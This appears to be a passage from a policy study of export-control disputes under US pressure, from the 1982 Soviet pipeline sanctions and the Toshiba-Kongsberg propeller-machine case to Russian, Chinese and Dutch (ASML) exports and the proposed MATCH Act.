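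The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) supported the American government's firm stance, arguing that the dispute had drawn attention to the weakness of the Soviet economy and the danger of depending on Soviet energy. But the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) reported that the sanctions had made the project a matter of national prestige for Moscow and given the Soviets a chance to sow dissension in the alliance. Hardt (1982), a Congressional Research Service specialist, described the administration's remaining argument, that the dispute would strengthen the case for limits on credit. If the embargo was mainly a bargaining chip, the Europeans had less reason to treat it as a security measure.

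Reagan had also spared American farmers by lifting the embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, and in the summer of 1982 he extended the grain agreement by a year. The administration argued that buying grain used up Soviet hard currency, while selling gas would earn it. The distinction was real, but to people in Glasgow it looked as if the United States was exempting itself.

### Four milling machines for Leningrad

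While the allies argued about turbines, two companies were quietly preparing a more dangerous sale. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation, was looking for machines to cut large ship propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* links the organisation to the KGB. Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary. Officials were already watching Wako Koeki because it traded with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, a large trading house, took over the export contract.

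*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* ("Silent propeller in a great-power storm"), by the historian Wicken (1988), is the fullest account of the Norwegian side. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed at least 100 tonnes and could shape a propeller up to 11 metres across. Each could control movement along nine axes at once, which let it follow the complicated curves of a propeller blade. The Soviet buyers insisted that the computer controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer, and that both companies supply better equipment than the rules allowed. Kongsberg signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981.

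CoCom's rules allowed controllers for two axes only, so the companies described two-axis equipment in their applications. Toshiba Machine applied to MITI in May 1981 to export a model called the TDP 70/110, which was not in its sales brochures, for use by an electric power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was shipping the permitted version of its NC 2000 controller. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983, and Toshiba Machine supplied four smaller five-axis machines in 1984.

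Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines, and technicians from both companies made repeated trips to Leningrad to install them. But nobody with the authority to stop the sale compared the export application with what was shipped. Japan had 34 export-control inspectors and Norway had six licensing officials, while the equivalent American office employed 488 people. Japanese and Norwegian customs officers checked companies' papers and otherwise relied on the companies to police themselves.

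### Ministries that also wanted the exports

In Japan, MITI decided on export licences without review by any other ministry or committee. It was also responsible for promoting industry, and it had already put that role ahead of export control. When the shipbuilder Ishikawajima-Harima sold the Soviets an 80,000-ton floating dock, the Japanese Defence Agency warned that the dock could have military uses, but MITI let the licence stand.

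According to Wrubel, the newspaper Yomiuri alleged in May 1987 that a MITI staff member had written a memo explaining to Toshiba how to get round CoCom's procedures. If that was accurate, at least one official helped the company break the rules. The evidence that MITI negligently missed Toshiba's fraud is much firmer, and negligence would have been enough to let the sale through. An understaffed office had little reason to doubt a respected exporter when its own ministry wanted exports to grow.

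In Norway, by contrast, the industry ministry owned Kongsberg and the trade ministry issued the licences, but the trade ministry had encouraged business with Eastern Europe since 1963. Kongsberg was also central to Norwegian industrial policy. From 1955 its managers, with allies in the governing Labour Party and the defence research institute, had built it up as a "crane" to lift Norwegian industry to international standards. By the 1960s it was the country's leading high-technology company, and its controllers sold well in shipyards around the world.

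The division that made the controllers lost money almost every year. Although its sales grew from 16 million kroner in 1968 to 232 million in 1982, it was fighting off closure that year. Bernhard John Green, the British manager who handled sales to communist countries, said that Kongsberg would have lost the Toshiba order if it had followed the rules. Wicken adds that the salesmen spent more than 100 days a year in the East and made friends among the Soviet engineers. Many engineers also saw the CoCom rules as a way to protect American computer companies.

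Kongsberg's managers deceived their owner, the Norwegian state, which was badly placed to find out. The industry ministry lacked both the means and the political weight to supervise the company, and Wicken quotes an earlier complaint from the defence ministry's procurement office that the state arms companies tended to tell the office what to do. In 1986 Norway's trade minister attended the opening of Kongsberg's sales company in Moscow, several months after a man who knew about the propeller machines had written to CoCom.

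### Kumagai's letter

The whistleblower was Hitori Kumagai, who had represented Wako Koeki in Moscow. He left the firm in 1985. Some accounts say he was dismissed, and others say he was refused a promotion. In December 1985 he wrote to CoCom's headquarters in Paris with details of the machines. Japanese officials later claimed that he had first demanded money for his silence.

CoCom passed the letter to Tokyo, where the companies denied everything and the government went no further. A year later the Pentagon sent two senior officials, Fred Iklé and Stephen Bryen, to Tokyo with a detailed account of the sale. Japan began a full investigation only after the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, contacted his Japanese counterpart directly. American officials told the Norwegians about the sale in January 1987. Norway's defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, explained that his government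 was sceptical at first because earlier American accusations had turned out to be unfounded. The Norwegian police began investigating in March and confirmed the breach within weeks. A Detroit newspaper made the story public in late April.

Lawyers whom Toshiba hired to investigate its subsidiary, Toshiba Machine, concluded that the sale was deliberate and that the subsidiary's top managers had authorised it, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Norwegian police went through Kongsberg's files and found that the company had sold 141 controllers to the Soviet Union since 1974, 112 of them in breach of the rules. Wicken considers the figure of 112 misleading because it includes controllers sold before CoCom had settled what its rules meant, and many three-axis models that Norway could have licensed if Kongsberg had asked. By Wicken's count, 17 controllers gave Soviet factories something that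 the rules were meant to deny them.

Most of Kongsberg's controllers went to manufacturers elsewhere in Europe, which fitted them to their own machines and re-exported them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The police also found signs that American companies had broken the rules, and passed them on to Washington.

### How much quieter did the submarines become?

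Pentagon officials estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and that the United States would need to spend $25 to $30 billion to make up the loss. Senator Jesse Helms said NATO specialists used to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only 10. Others in Washington said the new machines alone had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth of its previous level.

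Soviet submarines became quieter in the 1980s, but much of the improvement had causes other than the machines. Submarine noise comes from the reactor's pumps, the engines and the flow of water over the hull as well as from the propeller. Norwegian defence researchers thought that the Soviets had been halving the noise of their submarines about every three years since the late 1960s through many small changes. The Sierra and Akula classes appeared in 1984 and 1985, so their designers must have settled most features before the machines reached Leningrad. Weinberger blamed the machines, but the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, blamed the spy John Walker, who had sold the Soviets naval secrets for 17 years and so helped them learn how easily the Americans could hear their submarines.

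Specialists in Norway and the United States also believed that Soviet workers could already finish a quiet propeller by hand, as American yards still partly did, though this was slow and took skilled labour. Norwegian officials concluded that the machines mattered because they let the Soviets make quiet propellers faster, for a fleet of about 300 submarines. This is the most plausible reading of the public evidence, though the acoustic data that could settle it were secret. On this reading, the sale was a serious breach, but the $30 billion bill is not supported. The US Navy had spent or budgeted $15 billion on new ways of detecting submarines between 1983 and 1987, much of it before anyone in Washington knew the machines were in Leningrad.

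### The punishment and the reforms

In the summer of 1987, members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. Their anger had much to do with the trade deficit with Japan and with a dispute over American export-control law. Congress was about to loosen the controls, and a report from the National Academy of Sciences had encouraged the reformers. The Multinational Monitor (1987) named that report and the Toshiba disclosure as the two events that shaped the debate that year. Wicken concludes that the Pentagon's export-control office publicised the Toshiba affair to show that allies could not be trusted with American technology.

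Senator Jake Garn proposed banning all imports from both corporate groups for two to five years. Toshiba sold about $2.3 billion of goods a year in the United States, more than 100 times the value of the propeller contract. American companies relied on its parts, and IBM, General Electric, Motorola and others lobbied against the ban. Apple bought the printer for its desktop publishing system only from Toshiba. The Reagan administration also opposed the amendment, arguing that allies would be less willing to stay in CoCom if the United States alone punished them. The trade act Congress passed in 1988 was much narrower. For three years, it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and, with some exceptions, barred federal agencies from buying from their parent groups.

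The limitation period for the machine shipments had expired in Japan, which restricted the charges prosecutors could bring. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine only 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. In Norway, breaking CoCom's rules was not itself a crime, so prosecutors could charge Green and two others only with making false statements to the ministry.

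Japan's response went beyond the court verdicts. The government banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. The government also raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five, and the maximum trading ban from one year to three. It promised to increase the number of inspectors from 34 to 80, and planned to give the foreign ministry a role in export controls, which MITI had run alone. In 1989 Japanese industry set up a centre, CISTEC, to help exporters follow the rules.

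Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and reviewed its licences back to 1970. It proposed a new law that would punish breaches directly and extend the limitation period from two years to ten, and it planned to enlarge its licensing staff by about half. Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland set out the reforms in a letter to Reagan. By then Kongsberg was collapsing financially, the state was breaking it up, and a new state company had taken over its defence business. The new company had much to lose because it made the Penguin anti-ship missile, which the US Navy had recently chosen, and the Pentagon was holding up new contracts.

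### Why pressure failed in 1982 and worked in 1987

In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno offers an explanation for both disputes. He distinguishes a strategic embargo, which withholds goods that would directly help an adversary's armed forces, from economic warfare, which aims to weaken the adversary's whole economy. CoCom's members generally accepted the strategic embargo but joined in economic warfare only briefly, in the early 1950s, when the Korean War had frightened them. Mastanduno also argues that the allies took CoCom more seriously when the United States applied the rules strictly to itself, and that discipline suffered in the 1970s, when it became the most frequent applicant for exceptions.

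The pipeline ban was economic warfare by this definition. Gas turbines were not on CoCom's lists, so the European governments broke no promise by refusing to withhold them. The propeller machines were clearly covered by a strategic embargo that Japan and Norway had accepted. Both countries also had their own reasons to keep the Soviet Union from getting quiet propellers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) noted that Japan depended on sea lanes that Soviet submarines could cut, and that Norway, which was close to the Soviet submarine bases, would need supplies by sea in a war.

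Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) puts more weight on the leader's sacrifices. Using about a hundred sanctions cases and several detailed histories, including one of the pipeline, Martin finds that other countries are more likely to join when the leading country visibly bears costs and an international institution supports the measure. The pipeline embargo did cost American companies business. Caterpillar, for example, lost an order for pipe-laying machines to Komatsu of Japan. But the grain sales made it hard to believe that Washington was ready to bear costs in general, and no institution had endorsed the ban.

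Martin's argument fits 1987 less well. CoCom supported the American complaint, but American companies lobbied to avoid the costs of a Toshiba ban and largely succeeded. The threat worked anyway because Toshiba and Kongsberg had far more to lose in the United States than they had earned from the Leningrad sales, and because their governments did not want to defend them. The United States had a stronger legal claim in 1982, since the turbines used American designs and rotors, whereas the propeller machines contained no American technology that would have brought them under American export law. But the claim over the turbines made matters worse by turning a quarrel about Soviet gas into one about sovereignty, and European governments could publicly defend their exporters as law-abiding companies with valid contracts.

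Open refusal also left Washington with little to investigate or correct, because Britain and France had stated their policy and meant to keep it. Where the problem was lax enforcement, as in Japan and Norway, Washington could ask for inspectors, longer prison terms and the involvement of a second ministry. Neither government had to abandon a policy to agree. The 1987 reforms are therefore weak evidence that pressure can move a government that has openly decided to sell. The MATCH Act, with its legal pressure on allies, would be closer to the 1982 attempt.

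## State-owned exporters: Russian rocket engines and Chinese nuclear and missile sales

Kongsberg's managers hid their Leningrad sales from the Norwegian state, which owned the company. In the 1990s American officials had to work out whether state exporters in Russia and China were also deceiving their owners. CoCom had restricted exports to both countries, and both were now accepting Western export rules or under pressure to accept them. The Russian government cancelled part of a large sale in return for American business. The Chinese government made repeated pledges while its companies kept selling, and specialists still disagree about how much its leaders knew.

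Both cases involve the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines that the G7 countries drew up in 1987 to restrict exports of rockets able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the technology to make them. The MTCR has no penalties of its own, so the United States backs it with sanctions under American law.

### The engines India ordered

In 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet state agency that marketed space technology abroad, agreed to supply the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) with two cryogenic engines and the know-how to build more (Wisconsin Project, *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press*). A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. ISRO wanted one for the top stage of a new rocket, the Geosynchronous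 Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), so it could put communications satellites into high orbits itself. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported the contract's value as about $350 million, including training.

In May 1992 the US State Department announced that all members of the MTCR had judged the deal inconsistent with its guidelines, in a statement now on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The Bush administration then barred Glavkosmos and ISRO from receiving American equipment or selling anything in the United States. Neither Russia nor India belonged to the MTCR.

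Russian and Indian officials replied that the engines were useful only for peaceful purposes, and they had a good case on the engineering. Liquid hydrogen boils at about −253°C, so an army can't leave a missile fuelled with it and ready to fire. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article, points out that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. But the guidelines classify rockets by payload and range, regardless of intended use, and any rocket that can launch a large satellite exceeds the limit. The American objection therefore followed the rules, although stopping this contract did little for anybody's security. B in the earlier inequality was close to zero, and Moscow needed some other reason to cancel.

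### What Washington offered

In June 1993 the Clinton administration threatened further sanctions. It also offered Russia the prospect of "billions" in contracts, including the chance to launch American satellites, the Los Angeles Times reported. A place in a joint space station was also at stake, and a subheading in The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* read "No deal, no space station". In July the Russian government froze the contract and agreed to follow the MTCR.

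Members of the Russian parliament were furious. One group accused the government of trading away the country's interests for American political support, and parliament voted to review the decision to join the MTCR, claiming the right to ratify it. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) describes a hearing at which Yuri Koptev, who had led the Russian space negotiators in Washington, defended the settlement. He told members that American goodwill would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. Cancelling would also remove a potential competitor from the satellite-launching market.

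Governments rarely give public figures for such a choice. If the security benefit and the expected penalty are left out, the inequality compares $600 million with $350 million multiplied by the political weight of Glavkosmos. On those numbers, the Russian government had reason to comply unless it valued the exporter's income at more than about 1.7 times its face value. Koptev had negotiated the settlement and had good reason to make it look favorable, and the $600 million was a forecast. Still, the side payment did not have to be much larger than the loss.

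The loss was also smaller than $350 million, because Russia kept part of the business. In September 1993 Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed agreements on the space station and on commercial launches. Russia formally suspended the Indian contract in October, according to an ISRO annual report that The Week cites, and then renegotiated it. Under the new terms Russia sold India seven flight engines, as Flight International reported in 1995, and mock-ups for ground tests, but did not hand over the technology.

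The American offer does not seem to have changed Russian policy more widely. The Wisconsin Project's list, compiled from press reports, also includes Russian organisations' help with India's development of a submarine-launched ballistic missile, the Sagarika, from the mid-1990s. If those reports are right, Washington paid Russia to withhold satellite engine know-how while other Russians worked on a weapon.

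### Seventeen years to an Indian engine

As soon as Russia froze the deal, scientists at India's National Aeronautical Laboratory vowed to build their own boosters, according to The Independent. By 1995 India was spending almost half of its $330 million space budget on the GSLV and speeding up work on an Indian cryogenic engine. The rocket first flew in April 2001 with a Russian engine. ISRO first flew its own engine in April 2010, but the flight failed. Its first successful flight with an Indian engine came in January 2014, more than 20 years after the freeze.

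American pressure probably accounts for years of that time, since the original contract included training Indian engineers to make the engine. It does not account for all of it, because cryogenic engines are difficult to build and ISRO could fly without its own while it still had Russian ones in store.

The substitution was slow but eventually complete. ISRO's larger rocket, the LVM3, also uses an Indian cryogenic stage. The Week's *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO's semi-cryogenic rocket engines* (2026) mentions that it carried 36 satellites for the British company OneWeb in a single launch. Russian rockets had launched OneWeb's satellites until the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. India thus took over some of Russia's business about thirty years after Koptev had hoped to remove it as a competitor.

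Russia's restraint has also weakened as American rewards for it have ended. In December 2025 Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* reported that Moscow had agreed to give India the full technology of the RD-191M, a semi-cryogenic engine, which burns kerosene instead of hydrogen. In March 2026 The Week still described the engines as a possibility. India has belonged to the MTCR since 2016, so an American objection would carry less weight than it did in 1992, and Russia now has little American launch business to lose.

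### Missiles in crates

China's M-11 is a short-range ballistic missile that can carry 500 kilograms 300 kilometres, exactly the MTCR's limit. The Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2011) is the fullest public record of the dispute over it. In June 1991 the Bush administration sanctioned Chinese organisations for passing M-11 technology to Pakistan. It lifted the sanctions in March 1992, after Chinese officials had tentatively promised to abide by the MTCR. That November China delivered 34 complete missiles to Pakistan, according to later Senate testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center.

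American law set much heavier penalties for whole missiles than for parts. The Congressional Record's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996) reports that the CIA had photographs of missile canisters in Pakistan, but the State Department ruled that they did not prove there were missiles inside. In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed only the milder sanctions, for equipment. American intelligence agencies publicly confirmed in September 1999 that Pakistan had the missiles. The administration made its formal finding in November 2000 and immediately waived the sanctions in return for a new Chinese promise.

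The United States therefore took eight years to rule on a delivery that its agencies had spotted almost immediately. Republicans on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee accused the administration of delaying meetings and redrafting findings to avoid ever having to decide. The administration replied that the law demanded a high standard of evidence. Whichever side was right, Chinese officials could see that detection did not lead to punishment, so P in the inequality was low even though the chance of discovery was high.

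### Five thousand ring magnets

Between late 1994 and mid-1995, the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, sent about 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. Pakistan's gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the isotope needed for bombs, used a ring magnet in the top bearing. The New York Times put the price at $70,000. China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and the sale apparently broke the treaty's export rule.

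When American diplomats asked the parent corporation about the magnets in January 1996, it said it had "no information". A critic of the Clinton administration, writing for the Hoover Institution, calls this a lie and says the United States had intercepted a message detailing the transfer. The Washington Times broke the story in February.

Administration officials then disagreed for three months over how to respond. John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and the defence secretary, William Perry, agreed. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the trade representative's office argued that solid proof was lacking. American companies stood to lose business in China, where Boeing sold aircraft and Westinghouse had deals pending with the China National Nuclear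 Corporation. The government suspended export financing for American business there for a month.

On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. Chinese leaders had insisted that they did not know about the transfer, and the department found no evidence that the Chinese government had wilfully helped a weapons programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* compared the settlement to a consent decree in civil law, because China admitted nothing but promised not to make such transfers in future.

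### Promises and rewards

Chinese officials made five such promises between 1991 and 2000. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's chronology, which relies on press reports for several of the later sales.

| Chinese promise | American reward | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1991 and early 1992: tentatively, to abide by the MTCR | Lifting of the 1991 sanctions | 34 M-11 missiles reached Pakistan in November 1992, by Oehler's account |
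| October 1994: no exports of ground-to-ground missiles at or above the MTCR limit | Lifting of the 1993 sanctions | Chinese help with a missile factory in Pakistan, reportedly from 1995 |
| May 1996: no help for nuclear plants without international inspection | No sanctions for the magnets | Reports that the same exporter had sold Pakistan a special furnace, perhaps before the promise |
| October 1997: no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Permission for American companies to sell reactors to China | Chinese officials stopped a chemical sale to Iran in 1998 after an American protest |
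| November 2000: no help with nuclear-capable missiles, and published export rules | Waiver of sanctions for the M-11s | Twelve reported shipments of missile parts to Pakistan in early 2001; rules published in August 2002 |

In most cases the United States made its concession at once in return for a promise about the future. China's 1997 promise was different because its nuclear industry wanted American reactors, and China could have lost that trade later by breaking its word. The promise also held best, at least until 2000. American intelligence reports had described it as apparently holding, but dropped the remark in early 2001. The side payment to Russia had the same advantage, since launch contracts and space-station work paid out over years. But China gave up less in Iran than Russia did in India. Chinese officials had said that one nuclear project ended because Iran couldn't pay, and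 Iran had turned to Russia for its reactor.

### Rules on paper

The promises did lead to legislation. In the 1980s China's government controlled sensitive exports through internal procedures that neither foreigners nor most Chinese could see. It issued nuclear export regulations in September 1997, rules for dual-use nuclear goods in June 1998, missile rules in August 2002, and biological rules that October. Each set came out shortly before a meeting between the Chinese and American presidents. *Reluctant Restraint*, by Evan Medeiros, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, argues that American diplomacy played a lasting part in changing Chinese behaviour, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary. The timing of the rules supports that argument.

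Medeiros's earlier study, *Chasing the Dragon* (2005), found that the Chinese government responded most readily to treaties that spelled out which export controls their members had to adopt. Enforcement was by far the weakest part of the system. The commerce ministry had no computer database of the licences it had granted or refused, and officials relied largely on foreign intelligence to learn of illegal shipments under way. They also seemed unwilling to investigate large and influential state-owned enterprises. By April 2005 the government had publicized only two cases in which it had punished anyone for breaking the rules.

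China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not admit it. American and British officials told the Arms Control Association that they still doubted whether Beijing was keeping its existing pledges.

### Reactors at Chashma

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, admitted China in 2004. Its members agree to sell reactors only to countries that accept full-scope safeguards, which let international inspectors visit all of the buyer's declared nuclear sites, not just the plant that receives the goods. Pakistan could not meet that condition because of its weapons programme.

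Chinese companies had already built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. When the American embassy objected to that sale in January 1992, a Chinese foreign ministry official answered that the reactor itself would be open to inspectors and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty required no more, according to cables published by the National Security Archive (2004). China signed a contract for a second reactor on 5 May 2004, shortly before the group decided on China's membership. This contract was exempt because the group's rule did not apply to existing contracts.

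In 2008 China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, and in 2010 it promised a loan to pay for them. American officials insisted that China needed the group's permission and said they would vote against it. The Chinese foreign ministry claimed that the reactors were "based on" an agreement from 2003, before China joined. Kan (2015) reports in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* that the Obama administration did not press the matter hard. Its officials did not raise it publicly at their main annual meeting with the Chinese in May 2011, for instance. In 2013 China reportedly signed the formal agreement for the third reactor.

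The American position was awkward because in 2008 the Suppliers Group, at American urging, had exempted India from the same rule. India, like Pakistan, had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China then made much the same exception for its own partner, Pakistan, without asking for a vote. The Chashma reactors are less dangerous than the magnets because inspectors can visit them. But their sale can't be blamed on a rogue exporter, because the Chinese government arranged the loan and its diplomats defended the deal.

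### Did Chinese leaders know?

Some American officials and specialists believe that the Chinese government had lost control of companies out to make money. The National Security Archive suggests that the central authorities could not always control events as the economy grew more complex, and that the magnet sale may have been an example. In 2001 a witness told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's top leaders had clearly approved the sale of longer-range missiles to Saudi Arabia, partly to draw the Saudis away from recognising Taiwan, but that the magnets fell in a "gray area" where a company might not have needed approval. The magnet order was worth only $70,000, so ministers could easily have missed it.

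The companies may instead have been carrying out state policy. China and Pakistan both regarded India as an adversary, and China had been Pakistan's main arms supplier since the 1960s. By Khan's account, China gave Pakistan 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, enough for two bombs, along with the design of a weapon it had already tested. Khan had reasons to implicate others, but investigators later found Chinese-language material among the weapon documents that Pakistan had supplied to Libya. State Department analysts had concluded by 1983 that China was helping Pakistan produce bomb material.

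No trading company could have handed over bomb-grade uranium or 34 ballistic missiles without approval from senior officials, and probably from the army. Timing is weaker evidence of official involvement. The M-11s arrived two months after President Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan, which looks like retaliation, but Kan thinks officials had probably planned the delivery before Bush's decision.

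A better test is to compare how one company behaved with different customers. In January 1998 American officials learned that the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, which had sold the magnets, was negotiating to supply an Iranian nuclear centre with hundreds of tons of hydrogen fluoride, which is used to process uranium. The company planned to use false papers about the buyer. After Washington protested, Beijing stopped the sale. The false papers suggest that the company deceived somebody, which fits the first reading. But the episode shows that the government could stop this exporter within weeks when it wanted to, and American reactor sales gave it a reason to do so. Intelligence agencies reported no such complete halt in Pakistan.

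The other useful sign of whether a government approved a sale is whether it punished anyone. A government embarrassed by a company's unauthorized sale would normally do so, as Japan did in the Toshiba Machine case. The Chinese government rarely did, and its officials avoided investigating the big state firms, but this could reflect fear of powerful companies as much as approval of what they sold. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told the Senate in 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes acted on their own, and that in other cases "activities are condoned by the government".

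The evidence of state policy is strongest for the missile deliveries and the nuclear help of the early 1980s, and state policy is beyond dispute for the reactors. It remains uncertain for the magnets. Most plausibly, a company saw a small order from a country its government had armed for decades, and nobody thought it necessary to ask. In the inequality, Chinese leaders would have counted B as negative for Pakistan, because they thought a stronger Pakistan made China safer. Japan and Norway had sold to a country they feared, so Washington could appeal to their own security. It could not make that argument in Beijing, and a larger side payment might not have been enough.

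Many of the sellers that worry American officials today are private. The best known is Li Fangwei, also called Karl Lee, whom the United States sanctioned 14 times between 2004 and 2014 over missile goods for Iran. Washington offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest, but Chinese authorities made little visible effort to stop the trade. In April 2026 the State Department still described "entities in China" as Iran's main source of a range of equipment for its ballistic missiles, according to Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report warns Chinese entities continue to support Iran, North Korea*. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, the Chinese government has merged its export rules into a single system and now applies them to foreign companies that re-export Chinese goods. This makes it harder for Chinese officials to claim they don't know what private traders in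 China are selling.

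## The Netherlands and ASML

ASML belongs to private shareholders, unlike the Russian and Chinese state exporters, but the Dutch government has restricted its sales to China for seven years. The government first held back the company's best machines in 2019 and has tightened the rules several times since, mostly under American pressure. In late 2026, the government was trying to stop the US Congress from passing the MATCH Act, a bill meant to make it tighten them again.

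### Machines that need their maker

ASML's EUV machines print patterns on a light-sensitive wafer using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines use 193-nanometre light, focused through a thin film of water. Their patterns are coarser, but a chipmaker can get finer ones by exposing the same layer several times. This is slow and spoils more chips, yet it lets a Chinese plant without EUV machines produce fairly advanced AI chips. The dispute has therefore moved on to immersion machines. Nikon, in Japan, is the only other established maker of them and has a small market share.

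ASML depends on German companies, especially Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, so a rule that cuts its sales also eliminates jobs in Germany. After a sale, ASML's engineers keep calibrating, repairing and updating the machine. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.19 billion in 2025, about a quarter of the company's sales, according to annual report figures cited in Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, a Global Times article.

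Dutch ministers treat ASML, Europe's most valuable listed company, as a national champion. In March 2024 the economy minister, Micky Adriaansens, urged Europe to carry out its chip plans faster, as the Americans did (Cyprus Mail, *Europe needs fast, focused tech industry policy, Dutch minister says*, 2024). Later that month the cabinet announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, after ASML had hinted that it might expand abroad. The same government was supporting the American campaign to keep ASML's best equipment from China.

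### Seven years of restrictions

In 2019 the Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the ban has stood ever since. In June 2026 American officials alleged that one of ASML's most advanced machines had reached China anyway. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence for the claim.

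American rules introduced in October 2022 stopped American toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced chip plants, and Washington asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, answered that her government "will not copy the American measures one-to-one", according to Bloomberg's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat*. In January 2023 the three governments nevertheless reached an unpublished understanding, which is the basis of today's controls. The Dutch cabinet announced its part in a letter to parliament on 8 March. Euronews (2023) reported that the cabinet also wanted other EU countries with chip industries to adopt the controls, though the European Commission stressed that each member state decides its own controls. From September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion machines.

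In October 2023 the United States went further on its own and claimed authority over two older immersion models bound for certain Chinese plants, citing the American parts they contained. In September 2024 the Dutch government accepted the tighter rule and extended its own licensing to both models. This gave it back control over the licences, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington.

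ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this as the usual sequence, in which the United States tightens controls first and gives the Dutch and Japanese time to catch up. Dutch ministers complained, but no Dutch government reversed a restriction. On a visit to Washington in 2024, another economy minister, Dirk Beljaarts, said that ASML must be able to "do business as freely as possible" (Psaledakis and Sterling, *On US visit, Dutch politician talks importance of ASML, China trade*).

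### What the restrictions cost

ASML's annual reports show how its Chinese business developed under the rules. The last row is the company's own forecast.

| Year | Sales to China | Share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | €9.5 billion | 29% |
| 2026 | not yet known | about 20% |

ASML's sales to China more than tripled in the two years after the Dutch cabinet announced its export controls. Chinese chipmakers bought the machines that were still legal, probably in part because they expected further bans, and ASML could fill their orders while some customers elsewhere were postponing theirs. Without the controls, ASML would presumably have sold even more, including EUV machines. But the company did not shrink, so ministers did not have to justify a decline to the Eindhoven region, where it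 is based.

The Dutch record is therefore weaker evidence of self-restraint than seven years of compliance suggests. Downs and colleagues would measure that restraint by how far the Netherlands departed from what it would have done anyway. It departed a long way on EUV machines, because ASML had no competitor and China wanted to buy them. The restrictions on immersion machines were loose enough for the trade to boom, and the MATCH Act targets what remains of it.

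### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, and Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, sponsored a companion version. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

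- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines that China cannot yet make in volume at a comparable standard, and the Chinese plants that must not have them.
- Meanwhile American diplomats ask allied supplier countries to refuse licences for those machines throughout China, and to refuse both sales and servicing to the listed plants.
- After 150 days the departments either certify that every supplier country has complied or name those that have not.
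- For each country they name, they must issue American regulations that impose the same restrictions on its exporters.

The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps towards compliance. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the first deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the extended one in late August. The United States could lift its regulations for a country that aligned, and would have to restore them if that country later weakened its controls. The act would expire after five years.

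The legal claim over foreign machines would cover any machine with controlled American content, however little, and even one that merely contains chips presumed to come from factories using American technology. ChinaTalk judges that ASML's machines would be covered, and that a company that ignored the rules would risk fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology.

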